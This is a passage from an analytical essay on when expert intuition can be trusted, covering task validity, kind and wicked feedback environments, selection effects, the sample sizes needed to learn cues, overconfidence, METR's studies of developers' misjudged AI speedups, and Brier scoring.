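Nobody has calculated R_e for most professional tasks, so people often infer it from how well experts do. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on decision making, treats the lack of evidence for skilled stock-picking as a sign that the stock market has low validity. Kahneman and Klein reason the same way about long-term political forecasts, where experts failed so consistently that they attribute the failure to the environment. One objection is that this reasoning is circular. If experts' failure is the only evidence of low validity, then low validity can't explain that failure or help anyone predict it, and advice to trust experts only in predictable environments would amount to trusting the ones who turn out to be right.

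The definition of validity isn't circular, because R_e (how well the cues predict the outcome) involves no judge. But an expert's failure doesn't by itself show that validity is low, because low accuracy can also come from a low G (the judge weights the cues wrongly) or a low R_s (the judge uses them inconsistently). Kahneman and Klein attribute political experts' failures to the environment but baseball scouts' failures to the scouts themselves. Treating the two cases differently is reasonable only because there was separate evidence of what the scouts were missing.

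People can also fail at a task designed to have a right answer. *Expertise* describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 MBA students made 20 offers for a company and saw the result each time. In the usual version of the problem, the company is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, who knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. The company is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer, who doesn't know the value. If the owner accepts $60, the company is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 on average. Any other positive offer also loses money on average, so the best offer is nothing. Only 5 of the 72 students learned this. According to the course notes, the students failed even though the environment met the conditions for expertise. That is too strong, since 20 trials are hardly prolonged practice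 and a buyer who offers $60 still makes money on a third of completed deals. But it would be wrong to infer from the students' results that there was nothing to learn.

One way to tell whether a task is predictable is to check whether a statistical formula can predict the outcome. In a study that Hillel Einhorn published in 1972, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, in 193 biopsy slides from patients. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) lists the correlation between severity and months of survival as −0.001. But the pathologists had also rated nine features of each slide, and Robyn Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that a weighted sum of those features did predict survival. The task was therefore more predictable than the severity ratings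 alone suggested. The pathologists could see valid cues but couldn't combine them into a useful overall judgement.

A task is therefore at least as predictable as a successful formula is accurate, provided that researchers test the formula on new cases. A formula fitted to *n* cases using *k* cues unrelated to the outcome will still appear to explain about *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variation in outcomes among those cases. One study that Kaufmann and colleagues include gave insurance managers up to 64 cues about salesmen, with at most 200 profiles to judge. A formula fitted to 200 cases using 64 unrelated cues would appear to explain about 32 per cent of the variation, an R_e of 0.57, but would be useless on new cases.

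However, a formula's failure doesn't set an upper limit on validity, because the formula might lack the right cue or combine the cues in the wrong way. Suppose a machine breaks down whenever exactly one of two warning lights is on, and each light is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither light alone correlates with breakdowns, so a weighted sum of the two has an R_e of zero. A mechanic who looks at both lights together could still predict every breakdown. Militello's nurses also responded to combinations of signs, which a simple weighted sum can miss.

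Causal knowledge can also help show whether a task is predictable. Kahneman and Klein rely on it when they expect a burning building to give signs before it collapses, regardless of how well fire commanders have predicted collapses. Such knowledge is good evidence that cues exist but weaker evidence that anyone can use them. The officer in the hot, quiet house couldn't see the fire in the basement, and in a different house he might not have noticed any signs of it in time.

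The argument that stock prices already reflect public information is also causal. It is better than pointing to stock-pickers' failures because it explains what removes the useful cues. But it depends on how quickly and thoroughly traders use new information, and it doesn't cover private information. It therefore makes useful cues unlikely but doesn't prove that there are none.

A formula or an expert that consistently beats chance shows that a task has valid cues, but no comparable evidence can show that a task has none. Useful cues may therefore exist even if nobody has found them. Still, there is no good reason to rely on an expert's intuition without either a known valid cue or a record of success that implies one.

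### Political forecasting

Tetlock's study of political experts is a good test of these arguments. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He asked them how likely various outcomes were, usually that something would stay the same, go up or go down. Their expertise gave them little advantage. Kahneman and Klein write of such long-term forecasting that "The task is simply impossible", because large-scale history is too complex.

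They support this with a thought experiment. If the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can know how. This causal argument doesn't depend on how well experts have done. It shows that some enormous events depended on facts no forecaster could have observed, but not that the answer to every long-range question does. Someone in 1900 could reasonably have predicted that a larger share of people would live in cities by 2000, and changing those three eggs seems unlikely to have prevented it.

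Tetlock's own comparisons also count against calling the whole task impossible. He found no area in which the experts clearly beat crude rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, and formal statistical models did better than those rules. These results imply that at least some of his questions had valid cues. They are consistent with many of the questions being very hard to predict and the experts also making poor use of what was predictable.

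Better evidence of skill came after the 2009 article. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament in which Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore led a team called the Good Judgment Project. Volunteers gave probabilities for precisely worded events, most of which would be settled within a year, and could update them as news came in. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years and found that some people were reliably better than others. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between a forecaster's results in one year and the next at about 0.65, whereas pure luck would have produced a correlation of about zero.

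These results show that shorter-term political questions have validity, but they are weaker evidence for intuition. The forecasters could look things up, take their time and revise their answers, and many of them worked in teams. An expert who answers the same question immediately, from a feeling about the country, may do much worse. The results are also consistent with Kahneman and Klein's view of the long term. Tetlock and Gardner say that the experts in the 2005 study became less accurate as they looked further ahead, and were close to chance at five years.

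### Validity belongs to a question and a time span

The same field can be predictable over a short period and close to unpredictable over a long one. Suppose a country's political stability in one year correlates at 0.8 with its stability the next, and that earlier years add no further information. The correlation is then 0.8⁵, or 0.33, over five years and 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, over ten. With the G of 0.9 and R_s of 0.7 from the earlier example, an expert's accuracy would fall from 0.50 at one year to 0.21 at five and 0.07 at ten, even though the expert knows just as much about the country in each case.

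But a longer forecast can be easier than a shorter one. Anyone in London can predict that next January will be colder than next July, but few people could say whether next Tuesday will be colder than next Wednesday. Events can also be hard to predict over short time spans. In two studies that Kaufmann and colleagues list, social workers, psychologists and psychiatrists tried to predict which patients would become violent within a week of entering hospital, and their accuracy was below 0.2.

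The same list shows how much accuracy varies within a broad field:

| Judges | What they predicted or assessed | Accuracy (r_a) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 executives, managers and sales staff | Advertising sales for *Time* magazine | 0.75 |
| 38 security analysts | Returns on securities | 0.12 |
| 4 clinical psychologists | Patients' intelligence | 0.63 |
| 18 psychologists and case managers | Violence in the first six months in prison | −0.01 |
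| 9 nuclear medicine physicians | Significant coronary artery disease | 0.47 |
| 3 pathologists | Survival with Hodgkin's disease | 0.00 |

These figures are accuracies, not values of R_e, and the Hodgkin's study shows that the two can differ. The studies also measured outcomes in different ways. Still, they don't support the idea that business, psychology or medicine as a whole has high or low validity, so Shanteau's lists of professions are too coarse for this purpose. Whether an environment is valid depends on what exactly the expert is predicting, from which cues and how far ahead. For example, an engineer who reads a program written by an AI system might predict whether it will pass its tests today or whether it will be easy to maintain in three years. Success at the first prediction is little evidence of success at the second.

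### When the regularities change

Validity can also disappear. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how much flu there was from people's Google searches. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues report that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They attribute part of the problem to Google's changes to its search engine. For example, it began suggesting related searches, which could increase searches for flu terms even when there was no more flu. But Google had also picked its search terms from 50 million candidates using only 1,152 data points, so some of the terms may have matched by chance from the start. When predictions fail, it can therefore be hard to tell whether a regularity has lapsed or never existed.

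In the lens model, a single value of R_e can hide a change in the environment. Suppose a cue correlates with an outcome at 0.8 for five years and at −0.8 for the next five. R_e is 0.8 in both periods, because a formula fitted to the second period would reverse the cue's weight. But a judge who keeps using the cue as they learned it in the first period will be wrong in the second, since G has gone from 1 to −1. Someone who pooled all ten years would find roughly no correlation and might conclude that the cue had never been useful. Scholten and colleagues similarly criticize the lens model equation for not showing when a person changes how they use the cues. To detect a change in the environment, one can calculate R_e and the cue weights separately for successive periods, and test a formula on cases that come later than the ones it was fitted to.

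Experts don't automatically notice such a change, because the old cue still brings the old answer to mind just as convincingly. They will eventually discover the problem if they learn the outcomes. By the rough rule above, it takes about 16 new cases to tell an accuracy of 0.5 from zero. An emergency doctor might see that many in a week, but an executive who buys one company a year would need 16 years, and the market could change again in that time.

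A formula can become obsolete too, so replacing the expert with one doesn't solve this. Kahneman and Klein say that people must keep watching the formula's performance and the environment, but that this is hard to do well because people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions.

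## What kind of feedback produces sound intuition?

Experts usually learn a regularity by seeing how their judgements turn out, and this is the only way they discover that it has changed. But they can draw false lessons from outcomes even when a task is highly predictable. In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced a distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get plentiful, accurate feedback that links outcomes directly to their earlier judgements or actions. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

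*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story Hogarth used to introduce the idea. Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its first stages. He believed the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues before making his predictions. The predictions always came true, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

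The physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, and infected them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, got feedback that would have met most standards. Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is rapid and unequivocal, and typhoid is an unmistakable disease that appears within weeks. More practice would only have made him more confident. To discover his mistake, he needed to make predictions about some patients without touching them.

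### Where people learn and where they judge

In 2015 Hogarth and colleagues proposed a more exact test. People gather information in a learning setting and use it in a target setting. The environment is kind if the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. Their example is a personnel manager who has seen how past recruits with various test scores performed, and who must now judge new applicants. They list six ways in which the manager's experience can relate to the new task:

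| Experience compared with the new task | In the manager's case | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Scores predict performance perfectly | Kind |
| The same apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| Some relevant cases are missing | The firm never hires low scorers, so nobody sees how they would perform | Wicked |
| Some past cases no longer arise | The strongest candidates have stopped applying, and the manager hasn't noticed | Wicked |
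| The two overlap, with a systematic distortion | Recruits with high scores get excellent mentors, who improve their performance | Wicked |
| Nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has nothing to do with performance | Wicked |

More experience helps with random error but may not help with a systematic mismatch. If scores predict performance only loosely, a manager who hires enough people can learn how loosely. But a manager who has hired only high scorers will learn nothing about low scorers by hiring another hundred high scorers.

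Hogarth and colleagues point out that a kind environment with a lot of noise can be harder to predict than some wicked ones. Stock trading may be an example. Traders can see the price of every stock, including those they didn't buy, so their sample isn't distorted even if prices are unpredictable.

The 2015 test also leaves out part of the 2001 definition. Someone who has seen three perfectly representative cases passes it, but can't have learned much. Hogarth and colleagues recognize that small samples cause problems, but their classification doesn't cover sample size or delay. The manager who judges by appearance doesn't really fit the classification either, because the main problem there is an invalid cue, which better feedback would only reveal. The test is most useful as an addition to Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because it identifies feedback that is quick and clear but misleading.

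People tend to assume that the two settings match. According to Hogarth and colleagues, this is partly because the assumption is simple and partly because it's hard to know what to do instead. A manager who realises that low scorers are missing still has no obvious way to work out how they would have performed. A changing environment isn't always wicked, though. People who have lived through several winters can predict the next one because they have seen the pattern of change.

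A person's position within a field can also affect whether their environment is kind. *Educating Intuition*, quoted in Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, gives the example of emergency room physicians. Patients with minor problems go home to their own doctors, and patients with serious ones move to another ward, so the emergency physicians rarely find out what happened to them. A doctor on that ward may see the same patients for days and learn a great deal. The diseases have the same symptoms in both places, so Commoncog is right to separate the validity of a field from the quality of the feedback a particular person gets in it.

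Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's example of someone who learns in a kind environment, a meteorologist. She knows a lot about her subject, and she soon learns whether each forecast was right.

### Late, ambiguous and missing outcomes

Delay matters partly because people keep making judgements while they wait. Suppose a research director backs two projects a year and it takes three years to find out whether a project succeeded. By the time the first result arrives, the director has backed about six more projects based on the same untested hunch, and may have forgotten the reasons for the first choice. Commoncog recommends that people record decisions when they make them, as many investors do, so they can later compare the results with their original reasoning.

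An outcome can also come quickly but reveal little about whether the judgement was right. Hogarth gives the example of emergency physicians, who often can't tell whether a task is lenient or exacting. Shortness of breath can have a minor or a life-threatening cause, so the same kind of mistake can have very different results. Antibiotics treat many conditions, so a patient may recover after a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who hears only about the recovery may think the diagnosis was right.

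Other outcomes never reach the person who needs them. Hogarth and colleagues give several examples:

- Failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, so people who look at existing businesses overestimate a new venture's chances.
- Fund companies drop their worst funds, so the past returns of the remaining funds look better than an investor could have expected.
- Managers notice when an employee fails to finish the assigned work but rarely see how much more the employee could have done.

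People look less capable than they are when the work they're assigned limits how much they can produce. Suppose an employee could write 15 reports in a good week and 8 in a bad one, but the manager assigns 10 every week. The manager sees an average of 9, when the employee could average 11.5. Watching for longer won't correct the figure unless the manager sometimes assigns more work.

People's own choices can also hide outcomes from them. Managers may try a new process, find that it causes trouble at first, and never try it again. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. Suppose the process is good in the long run but goes badly at the first attempt half of the time. If every manager gives up after one bad attempt, half of them will think it's bad for the rest of their careers. Further use can correct a first impression that was too favourable, but managers who gave up never get the evidence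 to correct one that was too harsh.

An overseer who approves or rejects code written by an AI system has the same difficulty. When approved code breaks, the overseer can learn that they were too trusting, but they may never learn that some of the code they rejected was fine, because it doesn't get run.

### A reviewer with no skill and an 80 per cent success rate

In 1978 Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people have great confidence in judgements that research has shown to be poor. They considered judgements that lead to a choice between actions, such as hiring or rejecting an applicant, and that people later evaluate by the outcome. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises their model, in which the outcomes people see depend on the validity of their judgement and on three features of the task. The base rate is the proportion of cases that would turn out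 well anyway. The selection ratio is the proportion that people accept. The treatment effect is the effect of acceptance itself on the outcome.

Suppose a reviewer can fund 200 of 1,000 research proposals. She believes she can spot the good ones, but her choices are no better than picking at random. Half of all proposals would succeed without her support, and support raises the success rate of any proposal to 80 per cent. The expected results are:

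| | Succeed | Fail | Does the reviewer see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 funded proposals | 160 | 40 | Yes |
| 800 rejected proposals | 400 | 400 | No |

The reviewer sees 160 successes and 40 failures. She will probably conclude that she is good at her job, but any other 200 proposals would have done just as well. After ten years of this, she will have 1,600 successes to remember without having become more skilled.

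Her record would look much the same if she were skilled. Suppose another reviewer's ratings correlate at 0.5 with the true quality of proposals, a respectable level of skill, but funding does not affect whether a project succeeds. If ratings and quality follow bell curves and half of all proposals succeed, about 78 per cent of the top-rated fifth will succeed. That is 156 successes out of 200, slightly fewer than the unskilled reviewer gets.

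The selection ratio also has a large effect. With the same skill and no treatment effect, the second reviewer would be right about 88 per cent of the time if she funded only the top 5 per cent of proposals, and about 67 per cent of the time if she funded half. A high base rate can also produce an impressive record. If 80 per cent of all proposals succeeded without help, someone who chose at random would again get 160 successes from 200. The success rate among accepted cases is therefore poor evidence of skill unless one also knows the selection ratio, the base rate and the treatment effect.

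If the first reviewer looked up the rejected proposals, she would find that only half had succeeded, against 80 per cent of the ones she chose. She would probably take the difference as proof of her judgement, though it is entirely due to the funding. To test her judgement fairly, she could rate all 1,000 proposals and then fund the 100 she rated highest and the 100 she rated lowest. If her ratings are worthless, about 80 in each group will succeed. A gap of more than about 11 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

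That test is expensive if she has skill, because she'd be funding 100 proposals that she correctly thought were weak. Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same problem for a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and he concludes that he was right. To find out whether he was, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well. This would cost him tips if his judgement were good, so he might reasonably choose not to find out.

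People who understand the problem may therefore still not solve it. The way they remember outcomes also seems to make it worse. Einhorn and Hogarth cite experiments with simulated opinion polls in which William Estes found that people remembered how often something had happened, not how probable it was. To turn a count into a rate, people must also track the times when the event did not happen, which they tend to neglect. A reviewer with a long career will have many successes to recall, even if her success rate is low.

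The model shows that confidence in poor judgement can survive under a wide range of conditions, but not how common those conditions are. It applies most clearly where people act on their judgements and see the results only for the cases they accept. By contrast, a weather forecaster who predicts a dry day still sees whether it rains, and the forecast has no effect on the weather.

### How many cases it takes to learn a cue

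Even in a kind environment, people need enough cases. A statistician planning a study might ask how many cases would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real relationship between a cue and an outcome. The usual test would raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if there were no relationship. For a correlation of *r*, the number of cases needed is about

n = (2.80 / arctanh r)² + 3

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detection at 80 per cent. The function arctanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is close to *r* itself when *r* is small. The required number of cases therefore grows roughly with the square of 1/*r*:

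| Correlation between cue and outcome | Cases needed | At one case a day | At one case a week | At two cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 1 month | 7 months | 15 years |
| 0.3 | 85 | 3 months | 20 months | Over 40 years |
| 0.1 | 783 | 2 years | 15 years | About 390 years |

These numbers are higher than those from the simpler rule of (2/*r*)² used earlier, which gives 44 cases for a correlation of 0.3. With 44 cases, a real correlation of 0.3 would pass the test only about half the time.

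This is a statistical benchmark and doesn't measure how people learn. It assumes perfect records, a single cue chosen in advance and a relationship that doesn't change, so people will usually need more cases. Even without those extra cases, the benchmark makes some claims of intuition hard to believe. A research director who backs two projects a year would need over 40 years of results to detect a correlation of 0.3, and the field would almost certainly have changed by then.

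Ambiguous outcomes further increase the number of cases needed to detect a cue. Suppose a cue correlates at 0.3 with how well projects really turn out, but half of the variation in the recorded results comes from assessment errors. The cue's correlation with the recorded results is only 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21, and detecting it takes about 172 cases instead of 85.

Selection can be a worse problem. Suppose a reviewer's ratings correlate at 0.3 with project quality across all proposals, but only the fifth that the reviewer rates highest get funding. The funded proposals have fairly high ratings, so their ratings vary less, and the correlation among them falls to about 0.15, assuming ratings and quality follow bell curves. Detecting that correlation would take about 370 funded projects, out of more than 1,800 proposals.

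Strong cues take far fewer cases to learn. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.8 takes about 10. If the combinations of signs that neonatal nurses used were strong cues, this may partly explain why Militello found so little difference between nurses with two years' experience and those with ten. People can also learn from other people's cases. A research director who closely followed 20 of other people's projects a year could reach 85 cases in just over four years, but would need to know how those projects looked at the start as well as how they ended.

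### What people learn from outcomes alone

Laboratory studies suggest that people struggle to learn from outcomes even when they see many of them. In the lens model studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, feedback on the outcome alone made no detectable difference to accuracy. William Balzer, Michael Doherty and Raymond O'Connor reached a similar conclusion in a 1989 review. They found that people benefited more from information about how the cues related to the outcome.

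One likely reason is that single outcomes are often misleading when a task is noisy. If a cue correlates with an outcome at 0.3 and both follow bell curves, a case that is above average on the cue will be above average on the outcome only about 60 per cent of the time, so about two cases in five will seem to contradict the rule. Someone who changes their mind after each contradiction will use the cue inconsistently and be less accurate, even if they started with the right idea. Telling them that the cue is valid but weak gives them a reason to ignore individual failures.

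Everyday experience is usually harder to learn from than an experiment, where people at least know that the researchers want them to find a rule. Einhorn and Hogarth summarise a 1980 article in which the psychologist Berndt Brehmer argued that people outside the laboratory may not know there is anything to learn. If they do, they may not know what it is, or be able to tell whether they have learned it. Einhorn and Hogarth illustrate this last problem by asking what, if anything, the United States learned from the war in Vietnam.

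People may also fail to look for help because they don't realise they need it. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants used five cues to judge whether potential jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult a formula that was correct for 77 per cent of the jurors, but they seldom did. They were less accurate than the formula and highly overconfident.

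Despite these results, people may still be able to learn from outcomes. Laboratory tasks often last for only a hundred or so trials with unfamiliar cues, while some professionals get feedback every working day for years. Weather forecasters are the best-known example. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities for rain were well calibrated. For example, when forecasters put the chance of rain at 30 per cent, it rained about 30 per cent of the time. By contrast, Lee Ross and colleagues found overconfidence of roughly 10 to 15 per cent in more than 10,000 predictions that people made about their own and others' behaviour.

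Weather forecasters get unusually good feedback. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on 60 days in a year. If she is well calibrated, it should rain on about 18 of them. If it rains on 30, she has good evidence within a year that she is underestimating the chance of rain. She sees the result whether or not she predicted rain, and her forecast doesn't affect the weather.

Experience helps psychotherapists much less. In a 2016 study, Simon Goldberg and colleagues followed therapists over years of practice and found that, on average, patients' results did not improve as their therapists gained experience. Kahneman and Klein noted that therapists get poor feedback on their long-term judgements. A patient may get better for reasons unrelated to the treatment, or leave and never report back.

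This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the two professions differ in other ways. Murphy and Winkler measured whether forecasters' probabilities were right, while Goldberg and colleagues measured how patients fared, which depends on therapists' actions as well as their predictions. Weather may also be more predictable than people. Still, the contrast fits the view that experience produces skill only when it comes with good feedback, and it counts against the idea that years of practice are enough.

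### Can theory, simulation or transfer replace outcomes?

One objection is that people know many things they didn't learn from outcomes. An engineer can recognise a dangerous bridge design without having watched many bridges collapse. If theory, simulated practice or experience in another field can provide the same knowledge, a lack of outcome feedback may not matter much.

Theory can reduce the number of cases a person needs. Suppose a reviewer has 20 possible cues and doesn't know which one predicts success. If she tests all 20 and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5 per cent, she needs about 159 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting any particular cue with a correlation of 0.3. If theory identifies the right cue in advance, she needs about 85. If it also tells her whether the cue is a good or bad sign, she can use a one-sided test and needs about 68. At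 two cases a year, collecting 68 would still take 34 years.

An expert with a theory good enough to predict outcomes by itself would not need to learn from her own cases, but somebody must have checked the theory against outcomes at some point. Engineers can trust their calculations about bridges because other people have tested materials and built bridges. Likewise, new neonatal nurses could learn the signs of infection from Crandall and Gamblian's course because experienced nurses had already discovered them. Theory and teaching let people use feedback that others have received, so they are much less useful where nobody has received any.

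Someone who reasons from theory isn't necessarily using intuition. Hogarth, in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, describes a trade-off between the bias in intuitive responses and the complexity of deliberate analysis. An engineer may calculate correctly that a beam will hold without having any reliable feeling about beams. The lack of intuition matters little if there is time to calculate, but then we should trust the judgement because of the calculation.

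Simulation is a more plausible way to train intuition, because it gives people outcomes to learn from. Hogarth and colleagues report that Hogarth and Soyer had people experience the outcomes of a random process one after another, on problems that people usually get wrong when they read a description. Afterwards, people's judgements were quite accurate, and they were confident in them. The simulation can produce thousands of cases in a few minutes, with none delayed or missing.

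But these researchers knew the process they were simulating. If a simulated building collapses in ways that real buildings don't, a trainee firefighter will learn the wrong signs, and learn them quickly because the feedback is so clear. In Hogarth's terms, the simulator is the learning setting and the real fire is the target setting, so someone has to check that they match. Similarly, fire commanders who imagine fires between incidents can rehearse what they already know, but they can't correct a mistaken belief about how a fire behaves just by imagining one. Whether artificial practice cases could train overseers of AI systems also depends on how well those cases match real ones.

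Skill gained on one task often transfers poorly to others. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits until he could recall far more than most people. When the researchers gave him letters instead, his recall fell back to about seven. According to Einhorn and Hogarth, training people to be better calibrated on one task likewise had only limited effects on other tasks.

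In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that skills transfer between two tasks to the extent that the tasks share the same elements. The National Academies note that transfer should be perfect if training exactly simulates the conditions of performance, though training rarely does. So an expert who claims that experience in one task carries over to another should be able to explain what the tasks have in common, and preferably show that the same cues predict the outcome in both.

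If a software engineer has reviewed colleagues' code for ten years and found out each week why some of it broke, there is good reason to trust the engineer's sense that a colleague's program contains a bug. When the engineer then reviews code written by an AI system, some bugs will look the same, and the old intuition should catch them. But untidy code may have been a useful warning sign because careless colleagues wrote code that was both untidy and faulty. If the AI system writes tidy code whether or not it works, the engineer will have learned from ten years of excellent feedback to rely on a cue that no longer helps.

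## How can a particular expert's intuition be checked?

A predictable task and years of good feedback are reasons to trust experts in general, but a particular engineer can still be wrong about a particular piece of AI-written code. The engineer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, although asking about it is the easiest check.

### Confidence and the illusion of validity

Kahneman learned this while assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army. *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes one of the tests. Eight strangers with no badges of rank had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall. If the log touched the wall or the ground, or if anyone touched the wall, they had to start again. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who lost his temper and who gave up, then discussed each man and graded his leadership. When their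 observations of a man fitted together, they felt completely confident about how he would do as an officer.

Every few months, feedback from the officer school showed that their predictions were only slightly better than blind guesses, but this barely affected how sure they felt about each man in the next group. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, by analogy with visual illusions, which still look real to people who know they are false.

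He explains it by saying that confidence is a feeling, which depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind. Kahneman and Klein point out that flimsy and redundant evidence therefore makes people too confident. They also warn that people state such judgements too assertively, so others believe the judgements more than they should.

Suppose an assessor makes three observations of a candidate, each of which correlates at 0.3 with later performance. In general, if *k* observations each correlate with the outcome at *r* and with each other at *c*, their average correlates with the outcome at

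r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

If the three observations are unrelated to one another, their average correlates with performance at 0.52. But taking charge, talking the most and giving orders are nearly the same thing. If the observations correlate with each other at 0.8, their average correlates with performance at only 0.32, hardly better than a single observation. Correlated observations are therefore weaker evidence, yet they give the assessor a coherent picture of a candidate more often. Assuming bell curves, all three will fall on the same side of the average for 69 per cent of candidates, compared with 25 per cent if they were unrelated.

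Confidence can still be informative, as it is with well-calibrated weather forecasters. But we know they are well calibrated only because somebody compared their forecasts with the weather.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) tested how well software developers judge their own everyday work. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on the projects studied. These were all large open-source projects, meaning that anyone can read their code.

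The developers supplied 246 real tasks from their own projects, which took about two hours each. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. If they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date. They reported how long each task took and usually recorded their screens. After the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result.

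| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time, so the slowdown is only just distinguishable from no effect. But the whole interval is far from the 20 per cent saving the developers believed they had made.

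The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. This looks like fractionated expertise, and feedback probably explains some of it. Developers find out how long each task takes, but not how long it would have taken with the other method. The coin flip allowed a comparison of average times with and without AI, which no developer could make from memory.

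Developers may also have judged speed by effort. Some said AI made the work easier. When using AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing, which could easily make an hour feel shorter. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier. They also warn against generalising the slowdown to smaller or less familiar projects.

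METR's February follow-up (2026) used newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

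METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the study missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

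The follow-up is a good reason to stop citing the 2025 study as evidence that AI slows experienced developers down, but it doesn't change the finding that developers in 2025 misjudged what the tools had done for them. There is also some evidence that developers can tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6 per cent speedup across all the tasks in METR's new data, and 12 per cent on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If this holds up, their forecasts were of some use for choosing tasks, even if they got the size of the savings wrong.

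People's own estimates have since become much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with it. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier study. Each person's answers to different versions of the question were broadly consistent, but METR acknowledged that it had little way to test whether they were accurate.

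### Track records

If the outcomes are known, an expert's intuition can be checked by scoring their past predictions. For predictions stated as probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an expert gives each event in a series a 90 per cent chance, and 60 per cent of them happen. The expert's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. Someone who always said 60 per cent would score 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Someone who always said 50 per cent, which takes no knowledge, would score 0.25, also better than the expert.

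If events given a probability *p* happen with frequency *q*, their expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. It is 0.09 for the overconfident expert and zero for anyone who says 60 per cent. Because of this penalty, people who want a low score should state the probability they actually believe. Becker and colleagues used a similar squared penalty to pay the economists and machine learning experts for accurate forecasts. But they didn't let payments fall below zero, and they note that an honest forecast therefore might not always earn the most.

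Good calibration isn't enough. If 60 per cent of a set of events happen, an expert who says 60 per cent about every event is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. Suppose a second expert divides the same events into two equal groups, says 90 per cent about one and 30 per cent about the other, and is right about both frequencies. This expert is also perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.15 instead of 0.24 (lower is better). The difference comes from discrimination, which means giving different answers to cases that are different.

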